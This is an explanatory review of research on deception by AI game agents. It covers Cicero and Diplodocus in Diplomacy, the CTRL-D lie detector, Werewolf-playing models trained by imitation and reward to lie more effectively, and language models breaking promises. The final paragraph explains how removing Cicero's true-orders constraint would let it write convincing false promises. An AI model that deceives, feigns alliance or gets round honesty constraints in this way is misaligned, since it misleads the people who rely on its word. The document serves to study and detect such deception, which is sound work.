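Cicero won nearly every game. It was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players, who could reliably tell that it was an AI.

This result doesn't conflict with Zijlstra's account, because the measure counts only broken commitments, and a player who goes quiet before attacking breaks none. The measure can also overstate deception, since a player may make a promise sincerely and then have to break it to defend against someone else. Wongkamjan and colleagues still count this as deception because it misleads the listener.

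They also tested how much Cicero's messages help it win. In each of 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, only three copies could send messages. Those three sent either ordinary messages, only messages about moves, or messages drawn at random from old games. The best type of message gained only 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game) than random messages, a difference within the margin of error. By comparison, starting as France gained 2.8 more than starting as Russia. Cicero apparently wins by tactics, at least against itself. Messages may matter more against people, who can feel loyalty or hold a grudge.

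A program can mislead without sending messages. Zijlstra also described a game of no-press Diplomacy in which Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into one of Zijlstra's Austrian home centres. It then built fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support Zijlstra's, which had no tactical use and seemed to be an offer of friendship. Zijlstra began to cooperate and left Austria a little exposed, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. One game isn't enough to tell whether this was a planned trick. Diplodocus was trained to stay close to human play, and human allies also make friendly gestures, so it may simply have behaved like an ally until an opening appeared.

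### Finding lies with a program that learned to play

Learning to detect lies requires examples of them, and most logs don't mark them. For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov and colleagues had players in twelve games of Diplomacy record whether each message they sent contained a lie. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the games contain 17,289 messages, of which 842, or about one in 20, are lies. The lies include 286 about moves, 27 false excuses and 24 that withheld information.

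Wongkamjan and colleagues used these labels to build a lie detector called CTRL-D. It looks for offers that are too good to be true. A parser first turns a message into a proposal, which consists of orders for the recipient to give and orders that the sender promises to give. The recipient can accept the proposal or refuse it, which means giving the orders it would probably have given anyway. The sender can keep the promise or break it by giving other orders. CTRL-D scores these combinations with Cicero's value function, which estimates each player's future reward. If $V_R$ is the recipient's estimated reward and $V_S$ the sender's, the three quantities it calculates are:

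$$\text{bait} = V_R(\text{accept}, \text{keep}) - V_R(\text{refuse}, \text{keep})$$

$$\text{switch} = V_R(\text{accept}, \text{keep}) - V_R(\text{accept}, \text{break})$$

$$\text{edge} = V_S(\text{accept}, \text{break}) - V_S(\text{refuse}, \text{break})$$

The bait is what the recipient gains by accepting if the sender keeps the promise. The switch is what the recipient loses if the sender breaks it. The edge is how much better the sender's betrayal works when the recipient has accepted.

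Suppose Italy offers to stay in Venice if Austria moves its army from Trieste to the east, where it can attack Turkey. Using invented values, Austria's position is worth 0.20 if both do as proposed, 0.15 if Austria stays at home and Italy keeps its word, and 0.05 if Austria goes east and Italy attacks. The bait is 0.05 (0.20 − 0.15) and the switch is 0.15 (0.20 − 0.05). If attacking an empty Trieste is worth 0.25 to Italy and attacking a defended one is worth 0.15, the edge is 0.10. Austria should be suspicious because the offer is attractive, betrayal would hurt Austria, and Italy would gain from it.

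A small neural network takes these three numbers and a numerical representation of the message's wording, and predicts whether the message is a lie. The table shows results on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share of lies that the method flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked whether the message is deceptive | 0.095 | 0.551 |
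| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing promised orders with Cicero's prediction | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| Peskov and colleagues' network | 0.263 | 0.171 |
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| CTRL-D with proposals corrected by hand | 0.960 | 0.300 |

Llama, a general language model, flagged nearly half of all messages when asked directly, and its precision was barely above the 0.08 expected from random flagging. CTRL-D's figures imply that it flagged 20 messages, 19 of them lies. With so few flags, its true precision could easily be 0.8. Wongkamjan and colleagues aim to maximise recall, so that players get a warning when they may be about to be deceived. CTRL-D does poorly by that standard, since it missed 61 of the 80 lies, and is more useful as a source of rare but credible warnings. In 41 of the 61 misses, the parser found no proposal to evaluate.

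It did less well on a larger collection of games that included Cicero. It flagged 1.4% of messages, and human reviewers who compared the messages with the sender's final orders agreed with 72.7% of the flags. The reviewers could confirm only deception about explicit orders, so this test covers less than the players' own labels do.

Cicero's value function became part of a good lie detector, even though it learned to estimate who was winning rather than to recognise lies. This makes sense because knowing what each player would gain from a betrayal shows who has a motive to lie. But a player with a motive may still keep their word. CTRL-D's one false alarm was an offer from Germany to Russia that Germany honoured, although it could have profited from breaking it. The results in the table don't show exactly how much the value function contributes, because none of the baselines is the same network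 without bait, switch and edge.

### Learning to find and play werewolves

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves. They know one another and kill a player each night. By day, everyone talks and votes on whom to eliminate. Most of the other players are ordinary villagers, but some have special roles, such as the seer, who can check one player's identity each night. Wolves have to lie about who they are or at least avoid the subject, and they often pretend to be the seer.

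Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf*, recorded about 18,800 nine-player games between people, with some 6,000 hours of speech. One language model in their system summarises what players say, and another writes the system's own speeches. Between them sits a network called the Thinker, which chooses actions and what each speech should claim. Its training loss has three parts:

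$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{id}}.$$

The Thinker is trained by behaviour cloning on the human games, by reinforcement learning, and by predicting every player's true role. It therefore outputs both a prediction of who the wolves are and what to say about them, and the two can disagree. Cicero had no separate output for what to claim about its own orders.

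On 300 recorded games, the Thinker's votes as a villager were nearly as accurate as humans' and improved from one day to the next. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 identified players who had announced their roles but identified wolves at close to chance. Playing a wolf was harder to learn because wolves had to imitate innocent players' speech and disguise themselves, so Wu and colleagues gave the wolves' network five training updates for each one the other side received.

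People were harder to fool than AI players. Wolves controlled by the two best versions of the system won about 80% of the all-AI games that included GPT-4, but only about 64% of games in which one person joined eight AI players. Part of the drop may be because the all-AI games also included a weaker model that was reluctant to vote anyone out. But the human players also often found the wolves suspicious, for example because the wolves all voted for the same player.

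*Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates imitation from reward more clearly. The team collected 331 games from 17 experienced players, who also wrote down the reasons for their actions, speeches and votes. This log is unusual because the players explained their intentions to researchers instead of opponents. The team first trained the language model Qwen2.5-72B to imitate these games, and also trained it on explanations of Werewolf jargon, strategy guides and a role-prediction exercise. They then had it play against a variety of other models and trained it further on examples of good and bad decisions. A speech generally counted as bad if the other players voted the speaker out.

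The table shows how well each version judged players in 51 games held back from training.

| | Before training | After imitation | After reward stage | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly identifies a player's side | 63.9% | 79.3% | 78.4% | 76.1% |
| Votes for a wolf when on the villagers' side | 66.5% | 71.1% | 73.8% | 76.7% |

Imitation produced all of the model's improvement in identifying players' sides and made the model slightly better at this than the human players. Much of the improvement probably came from the recorded games, although the role-prediction exercise trained this skill directly.

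Imitation taught the model to lie, since the training material included advice on impersonating the seer. The reward stage, which rewarded speeches that kept the speaker in the game, seems to have taught it to lie more effectively. Villagers played by GPT-4o made more mistakes against the model's wolves after the reward stage than after imitation alone, such as poisoning their own side and protecting wolves. Against experienced human players, the fully trained model won seven of ten games as the wolves and five of ten as the villagers.

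These studies measure success at a role, which is not the same as lying. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) uses Mafia, another name for Werewolf. It counts everything a mafia player says as a lie and measures deception by how rarely GPT-4-Turbo can pick out the mafia from a transcript. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain that this is too crude, because a wolf can state facts and a villager can be wrong. They compared what 12 language models said as ordinary wolves and as ordinary villagers in 150 games. Wolves used more words expressing certainty and more expressing uncertainty. Five other models guessed the speaker's side from a single statement with 60.8% to 70.2% accuracy, where chance is 50%. But wolves also know their teammates and have a different goal from villagers, so these cues may reveal a player's situation without revealing whether a particular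 statement is false.

### Models that never trained on Diplomacy logs

General language models break promises in Diplomacy without special training on the game. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tracked four of these models as each played France in eight games against other language models. Another model identified France's promises and checked them against France's next orders. On average, each of the four broke between 35.2% and 51.2% of its promises. They broke 60% to 78% of promises to join an attack and 66% to 76% of promises to support another player's unit, but only 10% to 30% of promises to stay neutral.

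Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models break the promises that would most restrict them. Incompetence could produce much the same pattern. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but must submit exactly the right order to keep a promise of support. The game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders, and invalid support orders were especially common. The judge counted failure to act as a broken promise, whatever the reason. Human players marked about 5% of their messages as lies, but comparing that figure with the models' broken promises doesn't show that the models are less honest than people, because it counts messages rather than promises.

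Training on human messages changes how these models negotiate. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, fine-tuned three language models on 18,420 messages from players whose positions were improving. The models' style became more like people's, especially in how often they built rapport, complimented others and apologised. Li and colleagues did not measure lying, but their way of selecting messages is risky because it would include a lie that worked as readily as an honest offer that worked. Apologising, one of the tactics the models learned, can itself be deceptive, as Cicero's false excuse was.

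### Does the deception come from the log or the goal?

Poker programs can learn to bluff by pursuing a goal, without human logs. The effect of a goal is harder to isolate in language models, because even a model that has never trained on Diplomacy has read a huge amount of text in which people lie, negotiate and make excuses. So when the general models break promises, we can't tell whether a goal alone would have produced that behavior.

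A model trained to imitate a log can learn to make false statements without having a goal, and it can also learn when to make them. If Italian players usually lie to Austria just before attacking, the model will lie at the same point, and its lies will look planned. They will probably also work about as well as the originals, as long as listeners react like those in the log. The evidence that models select what they say for its effect comes from systems that added something to imitation. Ye and colleagues' Werewolf model was trained with a penalty for speeches that got the speaker voted out, and Cicero used a filter that discarded honest messages likely to make it lose. Neither result shows that a model represents the listener's false belief. A model playing a werewolf can learn that a certain kind of speech avoids votes without predicting what anyone will believe after hearing it.

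Cicero's design limited deception mainly by always giving the language model the real orders for the current turn. The planner could change those orders, and the filter could block a message, but neither could give the language model false orders. Removing this restriction would take no new training. If the planner chose to attack Trieste from Venice but passed on "Venice stays", the language model would write a convincing promise to stay in Venice, because it had learned from truthful players how such a promise sounds.
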